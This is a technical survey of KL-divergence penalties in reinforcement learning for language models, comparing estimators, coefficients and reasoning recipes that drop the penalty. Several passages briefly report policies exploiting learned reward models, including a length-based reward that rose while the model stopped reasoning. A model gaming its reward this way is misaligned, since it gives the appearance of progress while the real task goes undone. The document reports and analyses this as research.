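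The two papers are compatible because Tang and Munos report training reward, while Shah and colleagues report accuracy on held-out tests. They also use different coefficients. In the MATH experiments with fresh samples, the smallest β that Shah and colleagues tried is 0.05, which is 50 times the 0.001 that Tang and Munos used for their closest comparison and that verl suggests for k3 in the loss. Gains of about 4 to 19 percent at β = 0.05 may not be a good guide to results in a project that uses the smaller value.

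### Stale samples

The penalty mattered more when the samples were old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level lets the samples lag further behind the policy. They used 16 responses per prompt, up to 4,096 tokens each, and a β of only 0.005.

Training was stable with k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a level of 10, and k1 in the reward again led to better final scores than k3 in the loss on every test. Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

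The two stable configurations both pull the policy toward the reference. Bias alone can't explain these results, because none of the four configurations gives an unbiased gradient on old samples. With k1 in the reward, the code weights the penalty by each token's own importance ratio, and with k3 in the loss it uses no ratio.

k1 in the loss has no such pull, and on old samples it pushes the policy away from the sampling policy, as shown earlier. Shah and colleagues saw an effect even with modest staleness. When Qwen2.5-7B took several updates on each batch of 1,024, the instabilities of k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward became worse than with fresh samples, while k1 in the reward stayed stable.

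### Policies that start far from the reference

Distillation is a harder test of the estimators than ordinary training, because the student usually starts far from its teacher.

In the distillation experiment of Tang and Munos described earlier, the correct per-token gradient steadily reduced KL(π, π_ref), while putting k3 in the loss barely reduced it. These results contrast clearly with those of their low-divergence experiment, but measuring this divergence favors the correct gradient, since putting k3 in the loss optimizes a different objective. The results therefore don't show which student would be better at mathematics.

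*KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of models trained with k2 and k3 in the loss. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained with a reward for correct answers and a penalty, with β = 0.002, on its divergence from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Training rewards were similar, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition was 1.4 percentage points higher with k2. The competition has 30 problems, so if the accuracy averages 16 answers to each, as in the paper's main results, the difference is about seven answers out of 480. The advantage of k2 is plausible but could easily be chance.

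Xu and colleagues also tried an approximation that kept only the teacher's most likely tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. The reward fell early, and long responses became more repetitive. They think this happened because the approximation penalized other tokens too heavily. Unlike the top-k estimator of Zhang and Ba, this approximation has no sampled term to represent the rest of the vocabulary.

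Another result from the same paper conflicts with the advice to put k1 in the reward. When Xu and colleagues added the teacher's log-ratios to the reward, training collapsed early, but it was stable with k2 in the loss. One likely reason is GRPO's normalization, which rescales the penalty together with the reward. Another is that they allowed contexts of 20,000 tokens, and log-ratios add up over a response. If a student differs from its teacher by 0.1 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, the total is 1,000 nats, which at β = 0.002 subtracts 2 from the reward, twice the value of a correct answer. Small relative differences in this total between responses can then outweigh the reward for correctness. Shah and colleagues didn't test k1 in the reward under these conditions. Their MATH experiments with fresh samples used responses of at most 1,024 tokens, and their models started at the reference.

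The largest differences between estimators appear in diffusion language models. These models fill in masked tokens throughout a response over many steps instead of writing from left to right, so they don't provide the probability of each token given the previous ones. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the whole response as one action. It replaces the response's log-probability with the evidence lower bound, which is never higher than the true log-probability and is much easier to estimate.

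They compared the three estimators in the loss on Sudoku puzzles:

- With k1, the reward rose at first, swung widely and then fell to zero. The KL estimate became strongly negative.
- With k3, the reward stayed low. The gradient was usually moderate but had occasional extreme spikes.
- With k2, the reward rose steadily and ended highest.

The k1 result is what one would expect from a loss that can always fall further by making the sampled responses less likely. The k3 result depends on applying the formula to the whole response. If the policy's log-probability for a response is 10 nats below the reference's, k2 multiplies the score by −10 and k3 by about −22,000. Per-token k3, as in TRL and verl, doesn't compound differences over the response in this way, so the experiment of Ou and colleagues says much less about it. (Their appendix also prints a formula for k3 whose average isn't KL(π,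 π_ref), though the formula in the main text is correct.)

### Why a biased gradient can train well at small β

Biased estimators can be wrong in very different ways. Unlike k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward, k3 in the loss pulls the policy toward the reference, though with the wrong strength. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is why it is stable.

The effect of a wrong penalty strength depends on β and on how far the policy has moved from the reference. The next table compares the correct per-token multiplier, −log r, with 1 − r, the multiplier that results from using k3 in the loss. The last two columns show how much the error changes a token's effective advantage.

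| Token's probability relative to the reference | Correct multiplier | k3 in the loss | Error at β = 0.001 | Error at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.000004 | 0.0002 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.0014 | 0.07 |
| one tenth | −2.30 | −9 | 0.0067 | 0.33 |
| one hundredth | −4.61 | −99 | 0.094 | 4.7 |

The advantages in the earlier GRPO example were 1.73 and −0.58. At β = 0.001, even the error for a token at one hundredth of its reference probability is small by comparison. At β = 0.05, that error is larger than either advantage. The policy rarely samples such a token, but when it does, the penalty affects the update more than the reward does. This is one reason the choice of estimator could matter when Shah and colleagues trained on MATH with fresh samples but make little difference in Tang and Munos's experiments.

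A small β also shrinks the useful part of the penalty. With β = 0.001 and the correct gradient, the penalty lowers a token's advantage by only 0.0023 when the policy makes that token ten times as likely as the reference model does. If two estimators perform alike at such a small β, the most likely reason is that the reward determines almost every update under both.

A small penalty can still matter. In the asynchronous experiments, a β of 0.005 made the difference between stable and unstable runs. When every response to a prompt earns the same score, the reward term gives no gradient but the penalty still can, so even a small penalty's effect can accumulate over hundreds of updates. The penalty is also strongest on the tokens whose probabilities have moved furthest from the reference, which probably matter most when training starts to go wrong.

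## Reasoning recipes that drop the penalty

Many developers have set β to zero since early 2025, which is a small change if the reward already determines almost every update at β = 0.001. DeepSeek first cut the coefficient sharply, and in March 2025 several open recipes removed the penalty. Their developers argued that learning long reasoning requires the policy to move far from the starting model, that a checker stays accurate however far the policy moves, and that the reference model wastes memory and computation. Few of them tested the removal separately from their other changes.

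### DeepSeek's smaller coefficient

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used β = 0.04 in a setup that still resembled training on human feedback. The starting model, DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, could already follow instructions. A learned reward model scored the responses, which were limited to 1,024 tokens. The paper describes a KL penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimization of a reward model. DeepSeek made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. Apart from a low learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the penalty was the main restraint on the policy.

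A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used β = 0.001, a fortieth of the earlier value. One of the report's two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one that had only learned to continue text). Its rewards came from rules that checked the answer and the format. Its responses were limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Over 10,400 updates, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

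DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 updates. The penalty therefore measured distance from a recent version of the policy and did little to limit how far the policy could eventually move from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

DeepSeek first trained the other model, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand worked examples. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek kept β at 0.001 but set the clipping parameter ε to 10, where 0.2 is common. A token with a positive advantage then has to become eleven times as likely before clipping stops its update. For a token with a negative advantage, the lower limit on the probability ratio is −9, but the ratio can't be negative, so clipping never applies. DeepSeek warns that a smaller ε can discard the gradients of many tokens and a larger one can make training unstable.

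The two papers differ in reward, starting model and response length as well as in the coefficient β, so comparing them can't show which of the other differences made the smaller β workable.

### The recipes that set β to zero

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model and reached 50 percent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had brought the same base model to 47 percent with twice as many updates. *DAPO* removes the penalty, arguing briefly that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary.

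DAPO still clips the importance ratio, but to between 0.8 and 1.28, where the usual upper limit is 1.2. The higher limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise further. In one batch, a token with a probability of 1 percent can reach 1.28 percent before clipping removes its gradient, instead of 1.2 percent. The developers raised the limit because their early GRPO runs suffered entropy collapse, in which the policy's choices become almost deterministic and its responses to a prompt nearly identical.

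DAPO reports, in a results table, that the score rises from 30 percent with plain GRPO to 50 percent with the complete method as techniques are added one at a time. Removing the KL penalty is not one of the steps in the table. DAPO therefore shows that a strong recipe can work without the penalty, but it does not show that removing the penalty raised the score.

Liu, Chen and colleagues gave a fuller argument a few days later in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). In their view, the KL penalty keeps the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary with a rule-based checker. They added that dropping the reference model saves memory and computation and might improve performance. They also introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by response length and by the group's standard deviation. With β = 0 throughout, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours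 on eight GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7 to 43.3 percent (from 5 to 13 of the 30 problems).

They cited *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) to support the claim that dropping the penalty may improve performance. That paper, an open recipe for training base models, did compare runs with and without the penalty.

Some reasoning recipes kept the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo as further recipes without it, but reports that Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and still produced substantial improvements. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied DeepSeek's approach to a range of open base models, also kept the penalty in its objective.

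Later work often dropped the penalty with little or no discussion. *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO when training on very long outputs. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) set β to zero "for simplicity in optimization" and cited earlier papers that had done the same. *DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) wrote out the full GRPO objective, including k3, then listed a KL coefficient of 0.0 without giving a reason. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used DAPO, which has no KL term, as its default algorithm.

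| Recipe | Date | Starting model | β | Reason given | Other limits on movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B | 0.04 | limits over-optimization of the reward model | one update per batch, low learning rate |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base, tuned on worked examples | 0.001, with a moving reference | balances exploration and stability | very loose clipping (ε = 10) |
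| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B base | 0 | long reasoning moves far from the start | clipping to 0.8–1.28 |
| Dr. GRPO (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | a checker stays accurate; saves memory and computation | clipping |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | March 2025 | Qwen2.5 base models | 0 | better results in its own test; less computation and tuning | PPO's clipping |
| Wang and colleagues | November 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | simplicity | clipping |
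| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 base, after distillation | varies by domain, sometimes 0 | domains benefit from different strengths | clipping, dropping some stale responses |
| He and colleagues | May 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, after fine-tuning | 0 | none | one update per batch, low learning rate |

### Whether long reasoning has to move far

When the penalty is in the reward, log-ratios add up over a response, so the policy can diverge less from the reference model at each token of a long response for the same total penalty. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.04, the penalty cancels the reward once the log-ratios total 25 nats. A response of 1,024 tokens reaches that total at an average of 0.024 nats per token, while a response of 32,768 tokens reaches it at less than 0.001. At that length, even slight changes in style could incur a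 penalty larger than the reward for a correct answer. Lowering β to 0.001 raises the longer response's threshold to about 0.03 nats per token, close to the shorter response's threshold at 0.04.

*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that PPO's penalty may discourage the policy from writing longer responses because it is part of the reward. GRPO avoids this by putting the penalty in the loss. This is a good argument against keeping the old β and leaving the penalty in the reward when responses are very long. A smaller β or a different placement would also solve the problem, so removing the penalty isn't necessary.

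The quality of the reference also matters. In training on human feedback, the reference was usually a model that already followed instructions, so staying near it preserved useful behavior. A base model may behave badly on the prompts used in training. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with different templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The model averaged 38.2 percent with no template, 26.5 percent with Qwen's own template and 0.0 percent with the template from DeepSeek-R1. The penalty compares the policy with the reference on the same prompt, including the template, so with DeepSeek-R1's template it would pull the policy toward a model that gets almost nothing right.

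Still, DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept a penalty and improved greatly. A policy can evidently move far from its starting point if β is small and the reference is updated during training. DAPO's argument is convincing against a strong penalty toward a fixed starting point, but it doesn't show that a weak penalty is harmful.

### Whether a checker makes the penalty unnecessary

DeepSeek's experience supports the distinction that Liu, Chen and colleagues draw between checkers and learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because DeepSeek had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. A later training stage included learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 updates, because the policy could learn to exploit these rewards too if trained on them for longer.

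That stage kept most of the earlier settings, and the report doesn't mention a different β. If the coefficient was still 0.001, the penalty was too weak to stop the policy from exploiting a faulty reward. DeepSeek's remedy was to train on that reward for less time. A penalty this weak seems to offer little protection against a bad reward model, so a recipe with a good checker loses little protection by dropping it.

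Dropping the penalty has since spread to rewards that the argument doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues trained with β = 0, but part of their reward comes from a learned model that scores how concise a solution is. The reward used by He and colleagues scores each step by how closely the text of the model's action matches a reference action, even though correct code can be written in many ways. Both rewards could become less reliable as the policy changes, which was the original reason for a penalty.

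An exact formula can also reward the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues tried an existing reward that combines correctness with a function of response length. Responses became drastically shorter while the reward kept rising, and the model stopped reasoning and began producing final answers as if from memory. In another run, with a different length-based reward, both the reward and the response length collapsed. They then redesigned the reward so that a response earns credit for conciseness only if its answer is correct. On Qwen2.5-7B, this improved accuracy by 8.1 percent over ordinary GRPO and shortened responses by 19.9 percent, with no KL penalty. The result suggests that a learned reward can work at β = 0 when it is given only for answers that a checker marks correct.

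### What removing the reference saves

Dropping the reference model saves a moderate amount of memory. In 16-bit numbers, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter reference take 64 gigabytes. Training a policy of the same size with a standard optimizer typically needs about 512 gigabytes for weights, gradients and the optimizer's running averages. By this rough count, dropping the reference cuts the total by about a ninth. The reference also doesn't have to stay in the processors' memory the whole time. DeepSeek's system loads it to score a batch and then moves it to ordinary memory or disk.

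*Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives timings that help estimate how much computation the penalty adds. In the first 200 steps of training a 4-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a penalty, generating responses took 32.95 GPU-hours and updating the model took 15.13. The reference model needs only a forward pass, which takes about a third as much arithmetic as the forward and backward passes of an update. Even if the 15.13 hours went entirely to the policy's updates and the reference's forward passes, the reference would account for only a quarter of them, or about 8 percent of the total. That share probably shrinks as responses get longer, because generation then takes up more of the time.

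Savings of this size justify removing a penalty that does nothing, but they are a weak reason to remove one that prevents failed runs.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* adds that dropping the penalty leaves less code to write and less to tune, a practical reason that may matter more to a small team. A developer who keeps the penalty has to choose β, an estimator, where to apply it and perhaps a correction for old samples. Shah and colleagues found that a bad combination, such as k3 in the reward, can ruin a run that would have been fine with no penalty.

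### Runs with and without the penalty

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* tested its 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of a KL penalty in the loss and a KL penalty in the reward. The run with neither penalty was the most stable and had the best average benchmark score and growth in response length. The paper also reports that both penalties slowed training. This was the most direct evidence available to developers of the March 2025 recipes, and it contradicts the older expectation that removing the penalty would destabilize training. However, it comes from one model family and one kind of task.

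According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the Skywork-OR1 team tested the penalty on a different kind of starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With the penalty in the loss, the KL divergence soon fell toward zero and the score on AIME 2024 levelled off with little improvement, so the team trained without it. The reference was already a capable reasoner, so a poor starting model can't fully explain why the penalty limits improvement. A divergence near zero means that the penalty outweighed the reward, and a smaller coefficient might have avoided this.

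A comparison by Han and colleagues shows that a small coefficient can make little difference. They trained the Qwen3-1.7B base model with β = 0.001 and with β = 0, using ordinary GRPO and two versions with an extra reward. Each run lasted 500 steps and allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens. One extra reward favors short responses. The other, the paper's own "self-aligned" reward, measures how much more predictable the response is to the policy with the question in its input than without it. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and average response length in tokens.

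| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0.001 | Accuracy, β = 0 | Length, β = 0.001 | Length, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.37 | 53.97 | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and shortness | 52.64 | 52.82 | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-aligned reward | 54.13 | 53.31 | 602 | 560 |

For ordinary GRPO, removing the penalty raised average accuracy by 0.60 points. About two thirds of that comes from one benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, a set of school problems with altered numbers, where the score rose from 67.66 to 69.72 percent. On AIME problems, the score fell slightly, from 13.93 to 13.61 percent. The average gain could easily be chance, because with this number of test questions its standard error is roughly 0.6 points if the two models' answers are treated as independent. The error is somewhat smaller in practice because both models answered the same questions, but random variation between training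 runs adds to it.

With the self-aligned reward, removing the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.82 points and shortened the responses. Han and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits how strongly training optimizes whichever part of the reward dominates. On their account, ordinary GRPO without the penalty optimizes correctness more strongly, while the self-aligned version optimizes its extra reward at the expense of correctness. This is plausible and consistent with the argument about checkers, since the extra reward depends on the policy's own probabilities instead of an outside standard. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the difference is small. The version that favors short responses also has an extra reward, but its responses became longer without the penalty, which Han and colleagues attribute to correctness dominating in that version.

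A larger coefficient made a clearer difference in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which compared β = 0.001 with DeepSeekMath's original 0.04 on a model that answers questions about satellite images. The smaller value did better on three of four groups of tasks, including classification (56.3 against 53.9) and visual question answering (65.8 against 63.6). The larger value was slightly ahead on the fourth (57.8 against 57.2).

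Training was also less stable with the larger value. For about 200 steps, responses suddenly became very long and often nonsensical, then just as suddenly returned to normal. A penalty toward a fluent reference should have the opposite effect. One possible cause is GRPO's usual form of the penalty, k3 in the loss, which can outweigh the reward on tokens that are now much less likely under the policy than under the reference. For a token at a hundredth of its reference probability, this penalty changes the effective advantage by about 4 at β = 0.04, but by only 0.1 at β = 0.001. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and a single unstable episode could have other causes.

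Shah and colleagues found that smaller coefficients gave higher scores when the samples were fresh. Together with these comparisons, their results suggest that a strong penalty often lowers accuracy in mathematics and similar tasks. The difference between a coefficient of 0.001 and zero is much harder to detect. Most of the runs are also much shorter than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 updates, and developers of some longer runs later restored the penalty.

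### Different strengths for different domains and tokens

DeepSeek never adopted β = 0 as a general rule. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning that lasts thousands of steps. It reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

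The rewards differ between these domains too. For reasoning and agent tasks, the reward combines a rule-based check of the outcome with terms for length and language consistency. For general tasks, a language model scores each response against a rubric written for that prompt. If the penalty mainly protects against an unreliable reward, mathematics should need it least, as DeepSeek observed. But the observation also fits another explanation. The model already handles general tasks well before this stage, so moving away from the reference model could do more harm there.

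DAPO and Dr. GRPO trained only on mathematics and measured success mainly on mathematics, the domain where DeepSeek says the penalty is least useful. Their results are therefore a reasonable guide for training a specialist model, but a poor one for training a general assistant that has to keep its other abilities.

Vassoyan and colleagues (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, vary the penalty's strength within a single response. They studied a small language model on a simple arithmetic task and found that a few "critical tokens" had a very large effect on whether the final answer was right. An ordinary penalty weights a given log-ratio equally at every position, so it discourages exploration at these tokens as much as anywhere else. Weakening the penalty at the critical tokens made reinforcement learning more efficient on this task. This could help with long reasoning, where a policy may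 need to change a few decisions without changing how it writes everything in between. It is only a first test, though, and critical tokens may be harder to identify in a solution thousands of tokens long.

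## Why training without the penalty often does not collapse

Many reasoning recipes trained well without the penalty, although early work on human feedback gave good reasons to expect collapse at β = 0. The type of reward partly explains this. A learned reward model gives nearly every response a different score, so a policy can keep gaining by moving toward higher-scoring text. With a checker that returns only 1 or 0, the policy can gain nothing more once the answer is correct. Training on the policy's own samples also seems to keep it fairly close to its starting point, although the experimental support for this is stronger than the theory.

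### The optimum for a right-or-wrong reward

The optimum derived earlier multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With a reward of 1 or 0, every correct response gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every incorrect one gets a factor of 1. If the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the optimal policy does so with probability

p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

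Shu and colleagues give an equivalent formula. For p = 0.25, it gives 0.475 at β = 1 and 0.9999 at β = 0.1. The table adds two harder prompts and the coefficient from *DeepSeekMath*, 0.04. The last column is the smallest possible KL(π, π_ref) for a policy that is always correct.

| Reference's success rate | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.04 | Smallest KL if always correct |
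|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47.5% | 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1.39 nats |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.99% | 4.61 nats |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.999% | 13.8 nats |

Even at β = 0.04, the optimal policy almost always solves a prompt that the reference solves once in a million attempts. In practice, training would fail on such a prompt because the policy would almost never sample a correct response to learn from.

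As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference restricted to its correct responses, which keep their relative proportions. If the reference answers correctly with probability p, each correct response becomes 1/p times as likely, so every log-ratio equals −ln p, and so does the divergence. For p = 0.25, the divergence is 1.39 nats, and the penalty at β = 0.001 is 0.0014 units of reward.

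The always-correct policy is a poor choice when β is large. At β = 1, it scores 1 − 1.39 = −0.39 on the penalized objective, worse than the reference's 0.25. At β = 0.1, it scores 0.861, within about 0.00001 of the best possible value. Lowering β further hardly changes how often the optimal policy is correct.

Under a learned reward with a single top-scoring response, the optimal policy concentrates on that response as β approaches zero. Its KL divergence from the reference approaches minus the logarithm of the reference's probability for that response. If the reference's log-probability averages −0.3 per token, a 1,000-token response gives a divergence of 300 nats. With a checker, the optimal policy stops moving a few nats from the reference, so a small β gives nearly the same policy as a β approaching zero.

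At exactly β = 0, the optimal policy is no longer unique. A policy that always writes the same correct 1,000-token response ties with the restricted reference, since both earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.001, that policy's KL divergence of 300 nats would reduce its objective by 0.3, and the restricted reference would score clearly higher.

### How GRPO changes the effective coefficient

When the penalty is in the loss, GRPO divides the reward term by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but leaves the penalty unscaled. For a prompt with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the effective coefficient is β · √(p(1 − p)). This is half of β when p is 0.5 and about a tenth of β when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The penalty is therefore always weaker relative to the reward than it would be without the division, especially on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

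Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the effect over repeated rounds of GRPO. In each round, an idealized trainer computes advantages from the previous round's success rate and then finds the exact optimum for those advantages. The success rate follows the recursion

pₙ = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p) · exp( −1/(β · sₙ₋₁) ) )

where p is the reference's success rate and sₙ₋₁ is the standard deviation √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁)) from the previous round. (Mroueh adds a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.)

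For p = 0.25 and β = 1, the success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.77 in the first round and then slowly to about 0.81. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would stop at 0.475. At β = 0.1, the success rate is almost exactly 1 after one round.

Mroueh proves that every fixed point of this recursion, meaning a success rate that the next round leaves unchanged, is higher than the reference's success rate. The fixed points also agree with Yao and colleagues' result that GRPO effectively maximizes 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of p, because setting the derivative of that quantity minus the penalty to zero gives the equation for the fixed points.

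In every round, the exact solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by one factor for all correct responses and another for all incorrect ones. The relative probabilities of the correct responses therefore never change. For any β above zero, idealized GRPO raises the success rate without collapsing onto one correct answer.

Real training only approximates this. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with β = 0.1 and ten updates per batch. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. At this β, the recursion predicts near-certain success on any question that the reference model sometimes solves. The policy must therefore still have been far from its fixed points, unless the reference model never solved most of the questions.

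Results on individual questions matched expectations more closely. The success rate quickly reached 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely changed on those where the reference model had never succeeded. The analysis also omits clipping, which Mroueh names as its main limitation.

### Which correct answers survive at β = 0

Without the KL penalty (β = 0), any policy that puts all its probability on correct responses earns the maximum reward, whether it spreads that probability evenly or always writes the same response. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states this as a theorem. Some papers describe the optimum more narrowly. *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025), for example, says that the unpenalized maximum is a deterministic policy, which it calls total entropy collapse. A deterministic policy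 is only one of many maxima, unless only one response earns the top reward. Collapse is therefore possible but not required, and whether it happens depends on how training reaches a high reward.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that policy gradients lead to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. They describe each update as two operations. The first restricts the current policy to its correct responses, which gives the nearest always-correct distribution. The second fits the model to that distribution. If each fit is exact and the set of policies the model can represent has a suitable geometry, repeating the two operations leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π, π₀), where π₀ is the initial policy.

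The weak point is the exact fit. An ordinary policy-gradient update takes only one small step toward the restricted distribution before the policy generates new samples, and small steps favor responses that are already common. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, to which the reference gives probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, and one wrong answer with a probability of 0.75. The policy has one adjustable logit for each answer. An exact fit gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, preserving their ratio of 4 to 1. But following the exact gradient of the expected reward in very small steps gives these results:

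| Success rate | Commoner answer's share of correct responses | KL from the reference | Smallest possible KL at this success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (start) | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 94.2% | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| 100% (limit) | 100% | 1.61 | 1.39 |

The rarer correct answer eventually disappears, even though the more common one never earned a higher reward. The gradient for each correct answer's logit is its probability times the remaining error rate, so the more common answer always gains more. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the speed of training but not the path in this example.

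Shenfeld and colleagues extend their theorem to inexact fits, provided that the errors add up to a finite total. But a single inexact fit can shift the balance between two correct answers, and later exact fits will preserve the new balance. The policy then ends somewhere other than where exact fits alone would have led, even though the total error is finite. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally lack the geometry the theorem needs, and they present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

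Lochab and colleagues show that random sampling can start the same process even when the correct answers are equally likely. In their small simulated task with three correct outputs, GRPO reinforced whichever output appeared most often until that output dominated. A rare answer has little chance to recover. An answer with a probability of 1 percent appears in only about 8 percent of groups of eight responses, and it can't be reinforced in the rest.

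This process slows as the policy improves. In GRPO, a correct response has an advantage of 1.73 when the success rate is 25 percent but only 0.10 when it is 99 percent. At 99 percent, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain only correct responses, so they have no reward gradient. In the example with an unnormalized reward, each tenfold reduction in the error rate late in training takes about ten times as many steps as the previous one. A run can therefore reach high accuracy and end long before the policy settles on a single answer.

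The table also shows that a policy can collapse even when its divergence from the reference is small. Complete collapse onto the more common answer increases the divergence by only 0.22 nats compared with keeping both answers. When the reference already gives one answer a much higher probability than the other, a policy that produces only that answer is still close to the reference.

Trained models concentrate in a similar way. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), training with verifiable rewards tends to reinforce the most probable correct solution when a model has several. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks such as graph coloring, where a program can identify which valid solution the model produced. They measured how often two correct responses to the same problem gave different solutions.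 For Qwen2.5-3B, this rate fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five kinds of task.

The result is strong evidence that training doesn't usually end at the closest always-correct policy, which would keep the correct solutions in their original proportions. But it is consistent with the broader observation that these policies stay fairly close to the reference, because the models were still solving the problems and, as the example shows, such concentration can require little divergence.

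### How far on-policy training actually moves

Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in dozens of configurations on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The supervised examples for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1. To measure forgetting, they tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks covering skills such as programming and instruction following.

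At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO retained much more of their earlier ability than models trained with SFT. For mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the other benchmarks, while GRPO left those scores nearly unchanged. The GRPO models also diverged less from the starting model.

To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task in which a small network had to label an even digit with any even number and an odd digit with any odd number. They measured forgetting on a second task, recognizing clothing. Across training methods, a curve fitted to the divergence KL(π₀, π) on the digit task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, the R² was 0.71.

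Reinforcement learning usually penalizes the opposite direction, KL(π, π₀). In the toy task, this direction had an R² of 0.93, so the choice of direction made little difference there. The amount the network's weights changed was a much poorer predictor, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure used.

The toy task also allows a direct check of the claim about the closest policy. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels of the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence and trained a network on them with SFT. This network forgot less than the one trained with GRPO, so GRPO had stayed relatively close to its starting point but had not found the closest solution.

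They then tested which feature of GRPO was responsible. A simpler algorithm that trained only on the policy's own correct responses behaved much like GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad examples, all written in advance by other models, behaved more like SFT. Training on the current policy's own responses therefore mattered more than penalizing wrong ones.

### What happens with and without an explicit penalty

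Chen and colleagues tested the KL penalty more directly and found that it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. This exception shows that on-policy sampling doesn't always replace the penalty, even in runs that don't collapse. One possible reason is that instruction-following tasks often reward models for meeting checkable constraints. Mroueh cites a finding by Lambert and colleagues that models can exploit such rewards when the penalty is weak.

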